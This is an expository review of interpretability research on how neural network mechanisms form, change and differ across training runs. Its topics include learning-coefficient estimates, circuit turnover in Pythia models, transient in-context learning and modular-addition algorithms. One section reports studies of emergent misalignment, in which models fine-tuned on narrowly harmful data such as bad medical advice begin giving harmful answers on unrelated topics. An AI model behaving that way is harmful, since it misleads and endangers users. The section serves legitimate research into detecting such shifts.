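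Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so researchers estimate *λ* by sampling. They start at the checkpoint and repeatedly change the weights with a small gradient step, some random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. The procedure visits weights with a probability that falls exponentially with their loss, at a rate set by a number *nβ*. If the volume follows the power law above, the average rise in loss during this walk is *λ*/*nβ*. This gives the estimate

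*λ* ≈ *nβ* × (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

For example, with *nβ* = 30 and an average rise of 1.5, the estimate is 45. The theory assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum of the loss, which is rarely true mid-training. Changes in the estimate during one run, with the same sampling settings, are therefore easier to interpret than its absolute value.

When the LLC rises, a smaller share of nearby weights performs as well as the current ones, so the solution needs more precise settings. When it falls, the model has reached a solution whose weights can vary more without hurting performance. Researchers interpret a rise as greater complexity and a fall as simplification, but they can't tell from either change which computation changed.

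The theory also explains why complexity might rise in steps. It treats learning as a choice between regions of weights, and the preferred region has the lowest value of

*n* × loss + *λ* × ln *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples. With a million examples, raising *λ* by 10 costs about 138, so it pays only if the loss per example falls by at least 0.00014. As *n* grows, the preferred region can switch suddenly to a more complex one. This is a result about Bayesian learning, which weighs up all possible weights, whereas gradient descent follows a single path. How well it describes ordinary training is an empirical question.

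### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer, attention-only transformer with about three million parameters. They used the curve's turning points to divide 50,000 training steps into five stages, then looked for what the model had learned in each.

By about step 900 the model had learned common pairs of tokens. In the second stage it learned *multigrams*, longer patterns that may have gaps, such as an opening bracket followed later by a closing one. Previous-token heads began to form in the third stage, which ended around step 8,500. Induction heads began to form in the fourth, which lasted until about step 17,500. The LLC rose in most stages but fell slightly in the third, so new structure can begin to form while the solution as a whole becomes simpler.

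The calculation uses no information about induction heads, so the match with their formation is encouraging. But the team explained the stages after seeing the boundaries and did not identify the main change in the fifth. The boundaries also depend on what one measures. The prefix-matching and in-context learning scores changed mostly during the fourth stage, but the connection between the previous-token and induction heads had been strengthening since about step 2,000.

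An LLC for the whole model combines all its attention heads, so Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) introduced the refined LLC to locate changes within the network. They varied the weights of one head at a time and held all other weights fixed, which gave each head its own curve. They could also calculate the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code, to see which data a head had specialised in. The heads' curves separated during training as the heads took on different roles. Comparing the curves also revealed a previously undescribed circuit in which heads in both layers work together to predict multigrams.

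### Susceptibilities and four seeds

A head's refined LLC is still a single number at each checkpoint. *Susceptibilities* show how the head affects each individual prediction. They use the same kind of sampling as Lee and colleagues' influence measure, which compared the losses on two tokens. Here the sampling varies only one head, and researchers compare the loss on one token with the model's overall loss:

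susceptibility = −covariance(overall loss, token's loss − overall loss)

If changes that damage the head tend to harm this prediction more than others, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative, which means the head supports the prediction. A positive susceptibility means the head works against the prediction, perhaps by making a different token more likely.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) calculated susceptibilities for the transformer that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. The transformer has 16 heads, so each token in its context becomes a point with 16 coordinates. They plotted 260,000 of these points at several checkpoints using UMAP, which places similar points close together.

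At the end of training, about 95% of the variation lay along a single direction, which separated tokens that the heads broadly support from those they broadly oppose. The second direction accounted for only 2.6%, but it depended most strongly on the heads of the known induction circuit and separated repeated patterns from other tokens. That separation was absent from the map at step 9,000 and obvious at step 17,500. Between those steps, the second direction's share of the variation among the repeated patterns rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

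The maps also showed a structure that nobody had been looking for. Space characters that followed other spaces formed a separate group, arranged by how many spaces came before them. The team concluded that the model had learned to count spaces, perhaps with many heads at once, but they cannot explain how. The group remained when they changed UMAP's settings, but it is not visible in a plot of the data's three main directions, so it depends on finer differences that UMAP preserves.

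They repeated the analysis on three more models with different initial weights and data order. The table labels each head with its layer and then its head number, both counted from 0, so 1:6 is in the second layer.

| Seed | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Space group separated from the rest during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 1:6, 1:7 | Yes |
| 2 | 0:1 | 1:0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0:4 | 1:6 | No |
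| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 1:1, 1:3 | No |

The heads' numbers mean little, because the heads in a layer are interchangeable at the start, but the number of heads that share a job does differ between models. Even so, the finished maps had much the same layout in all four models, including the group of spaces, and the average susceptibilities followed curves of similar shape. In seed 1, the space group separated from the other tokens and later rejoined them. A similar separation occurred in seed 2 but not in the other two seeds, and Wang and colleagues do not know why.

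This suggests that models can reach a similar organisation by somewhat different routes, but the evidence is limited. The team compared the maps largely by eye, studied only seed 1 closely, and used the same checkpoints for every seed even though the stages began at slightly different times. Models with similar susceptibilities may also use different algorithms, because susceptibilities measure what each head affects, not how it does so.

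### A sudden change during fine-tuning

Abrupt changes can also occur after pretraining. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced this with an adapter small enough to follow throughout fine-tuning. It reads one direction of a layer's activations and writes along another.

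They tracked the direction the adapter wrote and found that it turned sharply within a short stretch of training. To see whether behaviour changed too, they amplified the adapter at successive checkpoints and measured how often the model gave misaligned answers. Misalignment rose abruptly at about the point where the direction turned. Amplification can reveal a tendency that is still too weak to affect the model's ordinary answers.

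Arnold and Lörch (2025) measured how much the distribution of a model's answers differed between checkpoints, and had another language model rate the answers for qualities such as alignment and verbosity. This let them estimate how much of the total change was in alignment. The behavioural transition came later than the peak in gradient size, which a researcher might have used to date it.

The model's internals and behaviour therefore changed close together when Turner's team amplified the adapter, but the size of the gradient peaked before the model's answers changed without amplification. Similarly, in BERT, grammatical attention appeared before grammatical ability. However, a peak in gradient size is much less specific than an attention pattern because it can have many causes.

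### From detection to forecasting

All of these methods can locate a transition in a finished run. To forecast one, researchers must use only the early checkpoints and a rule they fixed beforehand. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective. Nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition before it happens.

False alarms are a large part of the difficulty in detecting transitions. Suppose 5 of 100 runs are about to change, and a signal catches 90% of these but also goes off in 10% of the others. It gives about 4.5 correct warnings and 9.5 false ones, so about two in three warnings are wrong. Someone who examines only runs that did change would never see the false warnings.

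*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) evaluates its signal with an explicit threshold, a false-positive rate and a lead time. It summarises a chosen quantity at each step as a distribution and tracks how that distribution changes. In transformers learning modular addition, the error of this description rises around the time of grokking. This helps locate the transition, but a reliable rise beforehand would be a stronger result.

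*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) builds on earlier experiments in which the weights moved mostly along a single line during grokking. Suppressing the part of the gradient perpendicular to that line prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature of the loss surface around the path did not make it happen sooner. A change in curvature might therefore help researchers predict grokking even if it doesn't cause it.

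A test in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) comes closer to a forecast. Verma fitted a classifier to 998 runs to predict whether a network would still generalise much later in training, or would collapse or never grok. The classifier used information from epoch 1,000, including the weight norm, test accuracy and two measures of how the attention heads differ from one another. These two measures need little enough compute to be calculated during training. Verma tested the classifier on 50 further runs with new seeds and two strengths of weight decay that it had not seen.

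The best classifier had an AUC of 0.799, so it would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of runs with different outcomes about 80% of the time. Verma had set a threshold of 0.85 before looking at the outcomes, and so describes the measures as correlated with the outcome but not good enough to predict it. The two most important inputs were weight decay and the size of the weights, not the attention measures. The classifier also predicted only the eventual outcome, not when the transition would happen.

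Some forecasts don't use internal signals. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task the models could not yet do, and found that fine-tuning makes the ability appear in less capable models. They modeled how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, then extrapolated to no fine-tuning. According to Barez and colleagues, the resulting *emergence law* can predict from small models alone whether an ability will have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much computation. The law predicts how capable a model must be before the ability appears, but does not show how the mechanism forms.

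## Mechanisms that are replaced later in training

A mechanism can also disappear after it has formed. In modular addition, a cleanup phase of training removes the memorised answers, and test accuracy jumps at the same time. Other replacements are harder to notice. In language models, attention heads can lose their roles while the model performs the task as well as before. In some small transformers, one strategy replaces another while the training loss keeps falling.

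### New heads for the same algorithm

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens and has 154 public checkpoints. The team chose four tasks that even small models can learn:

| Task | Example | Expected continuation |
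|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When Anna and Tom met, Anna gave a book to" | "Tom", not "Anna" |
| Gendered pronouns | "Paul is a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" | a number above 32 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" |

At each checkpoint, the researchers scored every connection between components. The score uses gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if that connection carried activations from a corrupted input, such as a sentence with the two names swapped. They then searched for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

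Models of different sizes learned each task after similar numbers of tokens, and the attention heads used for it appeared at the same time or just before. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and success on the greater-than task followed. *Name-mover heads*, which copy the correct name in the indirect object task, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. On the indirect object task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the speed at which the heads form limits how fast models learn, but they did not intervene in training to test this.

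Some heads lost their roles during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. *Successor heads* respond to an item such as "Thursday" by making "Friday" more likely. The model's main successor head lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as a head six layers later showed more of it. Performance on the tasks remained stable.

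To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the team worked out the final circuit for the indirect object task. Induction heads supply information about the repeated name. *S-inhibition heads* use it to direct the name movers to the other name, which the name movers then copy. Copy-suppression heads also lower the logit of the repeated name. For each of the three steps, the team calculated

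share explained = effect of the heads with the expected role / effect of all heads that could influence the step

They identified the heads again at each checkpoint, so this share could stay high even when different heads filled the roles. It was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, with no dramatic shifts in any model of 160 million parameters or more.

This is good evidence that the algorithm persisted, though stronger for the last step than for the first. The team counted a head towards the first step if it merely scored above average for induction or for attending to repeated tokens, although they also inspected the heads by hand. They applied the measure only after every type of head had appeared, so we can't tell from it whether the models had previously used a different method. They acknowledge that harder tasks may allow more algorithms.

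*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) finds similar turnover among induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Most of the final induction heads appear within about the first 1% of training, but other heads that show strong induction at that point later lose the pattern. A researcher who traced only the final heads backwards would correctly find that they formed early, but would miss the heads that dropped out.

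*Time Course MechInterp* (2025) finds that in OLMo-7B, turnover is highest among heads specific to particular answers. Even between the final model and the checkpoint just before it, the overlap between the sets of these heads was only 0.2, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of six heads with two in common would have this overlap. A difference this large between neighbouring checkpoints may partly be noise in how the method classifies heads.

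Heads do not always change roles. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports preliminary observations that induction heads in a 14-million-parameter model kept copying throughout training. The model's small size alone is unlikely to explain this stability, because Tigges and colleagues found that circuits were less stable in their smallest models than in larger ones.

### In-context learning can fade

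A whole strategy can also disappear during training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on handwritten Omniglot characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled characters, followed by one for the network to label. Three of the eight were other drawings of that final character. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the sequence (in-context learning) or remember it (in-weights learning).

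To tell these strategies apart, the team randomly replaced the labels in test sequences with 0 and 1, which made remembered labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose above the 50% expected from guessing and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. Accuracy on characters with no match in the sequence slowly increased. Earlier researchers had used the same settings but stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, so the ability had looked permanent.

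This is roughly the reverse of grokking, because in-context learning, which works for new labels, gives way to in-weights learning, which works only for familiar ones. Weight decay again favoured the more general solution. At moderate strengths, in-context learning lasted until training ended, and in-weights learning faded instead. The researchers infer that in-context learning needs a smaller weight norm, which fits the theory of circuit efficiency. Too much weight decay made in-context learning fade again.

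Weight decay on the MLP layers or the image encoder reduced the fading of in-context learning, but weight decay on the attention layers alone did not prevent it. The MLP layers probably store the remembered labels, so this suggests that in-context learning competes with memorizing labels. Wider networks, but not deeper ones, also lost in-context learning more slowly, perhaps because they have room for both strategies. The team found the same fading when they replaced the characters with token embeddings from a language model, but they did not test language models themselves.

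### Two strategies with a shared second layer

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a two-layer, attention-only transformer to find out which parts changed. The model had eight heads in each layer and learned 12,800 characters, with two labelled characters in each sequence.

The strategy that replaced in-context learning was not pure memory. The network remembered which label belonged to each character, but it could use this knowledge only when the correct label was somewhere in the sequence. The team call this *context-constrained in-weights learning*. Suppose that in training, X always has the label 24, Y has 25 and Z has 26. When the network has to label X, the two strategies give these answers:

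| Earlier part of the sequence | In-context learning | Context-constrained in-weights learning |
|---|---|---|
| X 24, Y 25 (as in training) | 24 | 24 |
| X 0, Y 1 | 0 | a guess |
| Y 24, Z 26 | a guess | 24 |
| X 25, Y 24 | 25 | 24 |

The last row, with swapped labels, shows which strategy dominates. In-context learning dominated at first. The two strategies then coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. Eventually, the network gave the remembered label.

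In both strategies, the second-layer heads attend to a label and copy it to the output, but the first layer adds different information at the label's position. During in-context learning, first-layer heads add the preceding character, as in any induction circuit. Later, these heads attend to the label itself. The team believes the heads then convert the label into a typical representation of its character, though it could not verify this directly. This would let the second layer keep matching characters in much the same way.

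To test this, they swapped layers between checkpoints of the same run. When they put the second layer from the end of training into any checkpoint after the initial plateau, the network behaved almost as it had before the swap. When they froze the first layer at a given checkpoint, later changes to the second layer hardly affected behaviour. The first layer therefore accounts for the switch, and the same second-layer heads take part in both strategies.

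### How the strategies help and displace each other

The team next trained a network on data that only in-context learning could solve, by changing the labels from one sequence to the next. The network got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when the team supplied the final second layer from the ordinary run. Parts built for the later strategy could evidently support the earlier one.

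But in-context learning had already shaped that second layer during the ordinary run. The team therefore trained another network on data that allowed only the context-constrained strategy, and used its second layer instead. This also enabled in-context learning, but only when the layer came from a checkpoint between about 10 million and 32 million sequences. At earlier checkpoints the layer was too undeveloped, and by later ones it had probably become too specialised.

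In a further experiment, the team took checkpoints from the network that had learned only the slower, context-constrained strategy and continued training them on the ordinary data. In-context learning appeared temporarily when training resumed from early checkpoints, but never from late ones. A partly formed context-constrained strategy therefore helps in-context learning emerge, but a fully formed one prevents it. The team call this mixture of cooperation and competition *strategy coopetition*.

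They summarised it in a small mathematical model. If *E*₁ is the error of in-context learning and *E*₂ the error of the context-constrained strategy, the loss is

(*E*₁ + *μ*) × *E*₂ + *α*‖**a**‖²‖**d**‖²

The vectors **a** and **d** represent the first layer's role in the two strategies. Both errors depend on two shared vectors, which represent the second layer. The term with *α* penalises keeping both versions of the first layer. The constant *μ* gives the slower strategy an advantage. Suppose *μ* is 0.1 and *E*₂ is 1 before the network has learned anything. Perfect in-context learning then reduces the loss to 0.1, whereas perfecting the slower strategy and dropping **a** reduces it to 0. The team made **d** eight times as long as **a** so that **d** would take longer to learn. In the simulation, in-context learning emerged first and then disappeared.

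If *μ* is zero, either strategy can bring the loss to zero, so the faster one should remain. The team looked for a change to the data that would remove in-context learning's disadvantage in the same way. In-context learning ordinarily requires matching two different drawings of a character, so the team made the drawing in the sequence identical to the one the network had to label. Each character still had 20 drawings, so remembering the labels was no easier or harder.

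With this change, in-context learning persisted in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer setup from 2023, although that comparison is less conclusive because in-context learning had not fully faded in the ordinary run either. The experiment is good evidence for the model because the team used the model to choose the change before seeing the result.

### When a simpler strategy gets in the way

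An early strategy can also slow down the one that replaces it. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, for example, transformers counted how common each symbol was before they learned to count which symbols followed which. The best strategy for that task is to estimate the probability that symbol *j* follows symbol *i* as

(*c*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*N*ᵢ + *k*)

where *c*ᵢⱼ counts how often *j* has followed *i* so far, *N*ᵢ counts how often any symbol has followed *i*, and *k* is the number of possible symbols. With two symbols, if B has followed A in six out of eight cases, the estimate is 7/10.

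Edelman and colleagues tested whether the simpler strategy of counting single symbols was a useful step towards the better one. They trained transformers on data that made counting useless. For example, if each of two symbols is followed by the other 90% of the time, both are equally common, so counting them does not help. Transformers trained on such data learned the better strategy faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. The simpler strategy was therefore unnecessary, and it probably caused some of the delay. However, the new data also changed which transitions the networks saw, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the simpler strategy.

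A mathematical analysis of a simplified two-layer model suggests why the delay occurs. At first, the gradient pushes the first layer mostly towards the current token instead of the previous one. Since the second layer does not yet match symbols, the model in effect counts how common each symbol is. The first layer receives a useful signal about the previous token only after the second layer has moved towards its own part of the solution.

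### Induction heads that change function

In some language models, individual attention heads appear to switch from one mechanism to another. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function vector is a compact representation of a task. For instance, when a prompt lists words with their opposites, certain heads produce a vector that represents the task of giving opposites. If researchers add that vector while the model processes a prompt without examples, it can make the model give opposites there too.

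To find function-vector heads, the pair averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples. They then inserted this average into prompts whose example answers they had shuffled, and measured how much it helped the model predict the correct answer. The top 2% of heads on this test and the top 2% for induction did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. Even so, function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads.

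Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They tracked both scores in the same heads, so this is evidence that individual heads changed, not just that one group of heads became less important while another grew. They found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function easier to learn, but they did not block induction to see whether function-vector heads would still form. Heads that already attend to relevant earlier tokens may instead be suited to both functions.

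The overlap in function also affects ablations. When the pair removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters learned from examples in the prompt about as well as when they lost random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads impaired this learning much more. Earlier ablations may therefore have attributed to induction the effect of removing heads that had both functions. But on the measure used by Olsson and colleagues, which compares the loss early and late in a passage, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters.

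### Inferring a history from one checkpoint

The final two-layer Omniglot network shows that a circuit's history is hard to infer from its finished form. When Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys, accuracy on the test of the context-constrained strategy fell from 98.7% to 57.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet a one-layer network can learn the same strategy. Someone who studied only the final checkpoint would see that the network relied on a seemingly unnecessary connection, but not that the connection had earlier supported in-context learning.

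The network trained only on the later strategy also developed a second layer that in-context learning could use, so the connection is not necessarily a leftover from the earlier strategy. But that network's second layer eventually lost this flexibility, while the one from the ordinary run still had it at the end. The earlier strategy may have had a lasting effect, or the ordinary data may have preserved the flexibility by continuing to reward in-context learning.

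An ablation at one checkpoint is valid evidence of what the model depends on at that point. But in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, a name-mover head found at 10 billion tokens would no longer have had that role at 40 billion. Researchers monitoring or editing a particular head during training would have to recheck its role, even if the model's performance had not changed.

Performance on the training task can also hide a change of strategy. In the Omniglot network, both strategies give the correct label on every ordinary sequence, and their answers differ only on altered sequences, such as those with swapped labels. To detect that one mechanism has replaced another, researchers must either examine the network's internals at several checkpoints or test it on inputs where the two mechanisms give different answers.

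## Small models compared across runs: shared algorithms, different details

In the Omniglot runs, one network labelled characters correctly by two different strategies at different points of training. Separately trained networks can differ in the same way, so a claim that they learned the same thing has to specify a level:

| Level | What two networks share | Example in modular addition |
|---|---|---|
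| Behaviour | The output for every input | Both answer 3 for 5 + 111 modulo 113 |
| Abstract algorithm | The steps, whichever features carry them out | Both add by rotation |
| Features used | The quantities they compute with | Both use frequencies 14, 35 and 41 |
| Components | Which part does which job | Neuron 7 carries frequency 14 in both |
| Weights | The numbers themselves | Every weight is equal |

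If two networks have identical weights, they also agree at every other level. Otherwise, agreement at a more detailed level doesn't guarantee agreement at a more general one. For example, two networks can use the same frequencies but combine them with different algorithms.

Models trained from different seeds rarely have the same components or weights, but this may mean very little. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights without changing the model's outputs.

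In modular addition, chance must also determine which frequencies a network learns. The network receives numbers as arbitrary symbols, so renaming every number *a* as 5*a* leaves the task unchanged but turns a wave of frequency 5 into one of frequency 1. With a prime modulus, such renamings can turn any frequency into any other, so training doesn't favor any of them. A task whose available features differ in kind is a better test of universality.

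### Fifty networks that combine permutations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used such a task in *A Toy Model of Universality*. A permutation rearranges a fixed number of items. Five items have 120 permutations, which together form the group S₅. The network receives two permutations, *a* and *b*, and has to output *ab*, the single permutation equivalent to applying them in turn. Unlike in addition, the order of *a* and *b* matters.

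The team's proposed algorithm relies on representations, in the mathematical sense of the word. A representation *ρ* assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The network looks up *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*) in its embeddings and multiplies them to get *ρ*(*ab*). It then scores each candidate answer *c* by

trace of *ρ*(*ab*) *ρ*(*c*⁻¹)

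where *c*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *c* and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when *c* = *ab*, because undoing *c* then puts every item back where it started.

For the standard representation of S₅, this score is the number of items that *ab* and *c* put in the same place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4. Wrong answers score at most 2, because two different arrangements of five items can't agree on exactly four. The Fourier algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and each frequency is a separate representation.

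In the network the team examined most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One was the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. The other was the sign, a single number that is +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. Removing the standard representation of *ab* from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, while removing the sign raised it only to 0.0009.

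The team trained both a transformer and a simpler network with one hidden layer on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found the same abstract algorithm in every network.

The features varied across 50 seeds. S₅ has six representations that the networks could usefully learn. Most networks used two, typically the sign and the standard representation, but some used more. Others learned a different four-dimensional representation or one of two five-dimensional ones. None learned the six-dimensional one. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the simpler networks, although they had more parameters.

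The order in which the networks learned representations also varied, within limits. On average over the 50 runs, the sign representation came first. It is easy to learn but only halves the number of possible answers. In the closely studied run, it appeared around epoch 250 and the standard representation around epoch 50,000. The networks did not otherwise learn representations in strict order of dimension, and networks with the same representations could learn them in different orders. In one run, two representations formed so far apart in time that the network grokked in two stages.

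Chughtai and colleagues conclude that weak universality holds but strong universality does not. Their results also count against the idea that efficiency alone determines which circuit a network keeps. The networks learned the standard representation more often than the other four-dimensional one, even though the other one gives better performance for the same weight norm.

### The dispute over cosets

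Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up for permutations of five and six items and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to the cosets of a subgroup. A subgroup is a smaller group within the full group, and it divides the full group into equal-sized sets called cosets. For example, all permutations that move the item in place 5 to place 2 form one coset.

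One of their example neurons helps to determine whether the item that starts in place 5 ends in place 1. The first permutation moves this item to some place, and the second moves the item in some place to place 1. If the two places are the same, the item ends in place 1. The neuron adds one number for each permutation:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first permutation moves the item from place 5 to here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
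| The second permutation moves the item from here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero only when the places match. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. The pair gives zero if the item ends in place 1 and a positive number otherwise. With 25 such tests, one for each starting and final place, the network can identify the permutation by elimination. Other neurons used the permutation's sign (even or odd), which also divides the permutations into two cosets. Every network had at least two such neurons.

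The two accounts overlap more than this suggests. A table recording which item goes to which place is a matrix representation of the permutation, and the standard representation is what remains after removing a constant part. So if neurons work as Stander's team describes, a researcher who looks for the standard representation of *ab* in the hidden layer will find it. Finding it there, and seeing that removing it harms the model's performance, cannot show which account is right.

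The two teams disagree mainly about how the network gets from *a* and *b* to *ab*. The evidence for matrix multiplication is also weakest at this step. The standard representation of *ab* explained only 11% of the variance in the neurons assigned to it, and *a* and *b* separately explained most of the rest. Chughtai's team worked out the multiplication explicitly only for one-dimensional representations such as the sign. The coset account explains this step in more detail, and Stander and colleagues designed causal experiments to test it. They still caution that, even on a small, well-understood task, two teams could study the same kind of network and disagree about its algorithm.

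Later researchers have tried to unify the accounts. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes a "*ρ*-set circuit" (*ρ* is the usual symbol for a representation) and uses mathematical proofs as well as experiments. Another attempt arose from a similar dispute about modular addition.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that networks can place numbers on the same circles and still add them differently. In the rotation method, which they call the Clock, the network multiplies sines and cosines of its two inputs. The alternative, the Pizza, starts by averaging the two positions.

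On a 12-hour clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies towards 2. The numbers 7 and 9 also add to 4 modulo 12, but their midpoint lies towards 8, on the opposite side. Every pair with this sum has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can add two numbers by finding which line their midpoint is on.

For a frequency with angle *w* per unit, the midpoint is

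cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × [cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2)]

The angle is half what the network needs, and the first factor can be negative, which puts the point on the other side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems, because

|cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*

At *t* = 0°, 45° and 90° the two sides are equal, and at 22.5° they are 0.54 and 0.71. ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). A second combination of the same kind gives the sine. The resulting score for a candidate answer *c* is approximately

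|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first makes the Pizza's answer weaker when the inputs are far apart on the circle:

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 7 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 4 + 8 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 + 9 | 1 | 0 |

When the inputs are directly opposite, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line and so doesn't identify the answer. A network avoids this problem by using several frequencies, each with its own circle, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

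The team's main test checks whether the right answer's logit depends on the difference between the inputs, *a* − *b*. The team divides the average spread of these logits among pairs with the same difference by the spread over all pairs. The result is near 0 if only the difference matters, as in the Pizza. A second test compares how the logits respond to small changes in each input's embedding. The responses match in the Pizza because averaging treats both inputs alike. They generally don't match in the Clock.

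Zhong's team applied both tests to two one-layer transformers that added numbers modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with equal attention weights on every position. The equal-weight transformer scored 0.17 on the first test and 99% similarity on the second, while the ordinary one scored 0.85 and 33%. When the team kept only one circle of the equal-weight transformer's embeddings at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula about 75%.

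Architecture largely determines which algorithm appears. Zhong and colleagues blended ordinary attention with equal attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly ordinary attention learned the Clock, and those with mostly equal attention learned the Pizza. They call the sharp change between the two a phase transition, but it occurs between training set-ups, not during a run. Wider networks needed a higher proportion of ordinary attention to learn the Clock, probably because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Some networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

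This division applies to only a minority of the networks. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy, 34% had embeddings that formed clean circles. With two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. Other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and the team left the algorithms that use them for later work.

The Pizza network also had three extra circles, on which numbers nearly opposite each other on the main circles sat close together. These could compensate for the main circles' weakness on such pairs, but on their own they gave only 16.7% accuracy. "The Clock and the Pizza" conjectures that the extra circles formed early to help with these pairs, and that weight decay later removed most of their influence. The evidence comes from the finished network, so the sequence still needs testing on checkpoints from training.

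### One approximate Chinese remainder algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only 10 is in both.

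A neuron can detect a coset if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, its wave repeats exactly every six numbers, so it responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on. With modulus 67, which is prime, the wave no longer repeats exactly every six numbers. The response is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6, 0.98 at 12 and 0.89 at 30. The team call a set of numbers with similar responses an *approximate coset*. In their algorithm, each frequency narrows the answer to approximate cosets, and the network combines several frequencies to single out one number.

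They also calculate how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network uses *m* frequencies chosen at random, so the right answer scores *m*. With probability at least *ρ* (here a probability, not a representation), it leads every wrong answer by more than *δm* if

*m* > [2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)] / [ln(π/*δ*) − 1]

where *n* is the modulus. For *n* = 113, a 90% probability and a lead of a tenth of the right answer's score, six frequencies are enough. Multiplying the modulus by ten adds only two. This helps explain why seeds can differ in their frequencies and all succeed: almost any handful will do.

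The team tested the account on networks with one to four layers, including Clock and Pizza transformers. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted. In the first layer, a simple wave in each input described nearly every neuron well. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves generally preserved the networks' accuracy, although fitting later transformer layers required more complicated waves. With modulus 66, the networks tended to learn frequencies that gave exact cosets.

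One important exception is that networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every available frequency rather than just a handful. Adding either an embedding or another layer sharply reduces the number, and the team don't know why.

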